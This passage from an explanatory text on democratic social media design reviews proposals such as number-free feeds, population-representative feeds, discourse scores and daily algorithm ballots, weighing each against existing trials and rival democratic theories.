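In the invented city, officials who dislike the leading proposal could make it less visible by switching to another order halfway through the round. The city can prevent this by publishing the limits in advance, applying any change only to the next round, and giving the decision to a panel that includes residents. However, a bad order will then stay in place until the round ends.

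### The Columbia proposals

In *Improving social media for democratic discourse*, Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues (2026), mostly neuroscientists at Columbia University, offer designers a catalogue of 32 mechanisms as a starting point for discussion. They acknowledge that nobody has seriously tried to design social media for democratic debate beyond small experiments. The table shows seven of their proposals and how far anyone has tried them.

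| Proposal | How it works | Nearest trial or existing product |
|---|---|---|
| Number-free feed | Hides public counts of likes, shares and followers | Instagram experimented with hiding likes for two years and now lets users hide them |
| Cognicons | One-click judgements such as "insightful" or "incorrect" | LinkedIn has "Insightful" and "Curious" reactions |
| Conversation graph | Labels replies as support, counterarguments or questions | Kialo, a site for mapping arguments, offers this for classroom debates |
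| Engagement summary | Shows users how varied their reading is | Balancer did this, and most users did not change their reading |
| Population-representative feed | Matches the mix of political views in posts to the mix among users | No trial described |
| Discourse score | Gives users points for citing sources, appealing to varied readers and changing their minds in public | No trial described |
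| Daily algorithm ballot | Lets users vote on what everyone's feed should favour that day | No trial described |

An existing product is weak evidence that an idea works. Cheng and colleagues interpret Instagram's option to hide likes as a sign that companies accept that showing fewer public numbers has benefits, but a company may offer an option simply because some users ask for it. In the simulation by Larooij and Törnberg, hiding the counts did not make the network less divided. The case for hiding counts is stronger on petition and proposal sites, because the experiment with 48 songs showed that visible numbers can change what people choose. Hiding them there also has a democratic drawback, since citizens could no longer check how close a petition is to its threshold.

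Of the proposals, the engagement summary most clearly needs more than its original idea. Cheng and colleagues cite the Balancer study as a model for measuring the variety in someone's reading, but that study also gives reason to doubt that information alone will change what people read. Their version would also let users set themselves a goal and have the software adjust the feed to meet it. Researchers could test this addition by giving one group only the summary and another both the summary and the adjustment.

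A population-representative feed is meant to stop the most active users from seeming to be the majority. Suppose moderates are 60% of users but write only 20% of political posts. To match the population, the platform would multiply the reach of their posts by 3 (60 ÷ 20) and that of everyone else's by 0.5 (40 ÷ 80). A moderate's post would then reach six times as many people as a similar post by someone else. This could correct a false impression of public opinion, such as one created by bots, if the platform can tell which accounts are real and what their owners think. But it would also limit a group that makes up 2% of users to about 2% of the attention, however urgent its complaint, while agonists want minorities to get more attention than their numbers would give them. Cheng and colleagues would let users decide how strongly to apply the correction to their own feeds, which should satisfy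 liberals but would let the most partisan users avoid it.

The discourse score raises a similar conflict. It rewards people who publicly revise their views, which suits a deliberative democrat. A tenant who spends two years repeating the same justified complaint about her landlord would earn few points, although a republican would consider hers the kind of complaint a democracy needs. Cheng and colleagues expect people to learn how to game the score and worry that it could favour inoffensive centrists.

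The daily ballot gives users the most direct say. In Cheng and colleagues' example, a day's vote raises local news by 30% and cuts viral posts by 20% for everyone in a region. They recognise that turnout may be low and suggest putting the one-click ballot at the top of the feed. If 5% of users voted and 60% of them wanted fewer viral posts, 3% of users would have decided for the rest. The platform would also still write the question and choose the options. To provide what Frey and colleagues call a constitutional layer, it would have to let users propose their own questions and change how the votes count.
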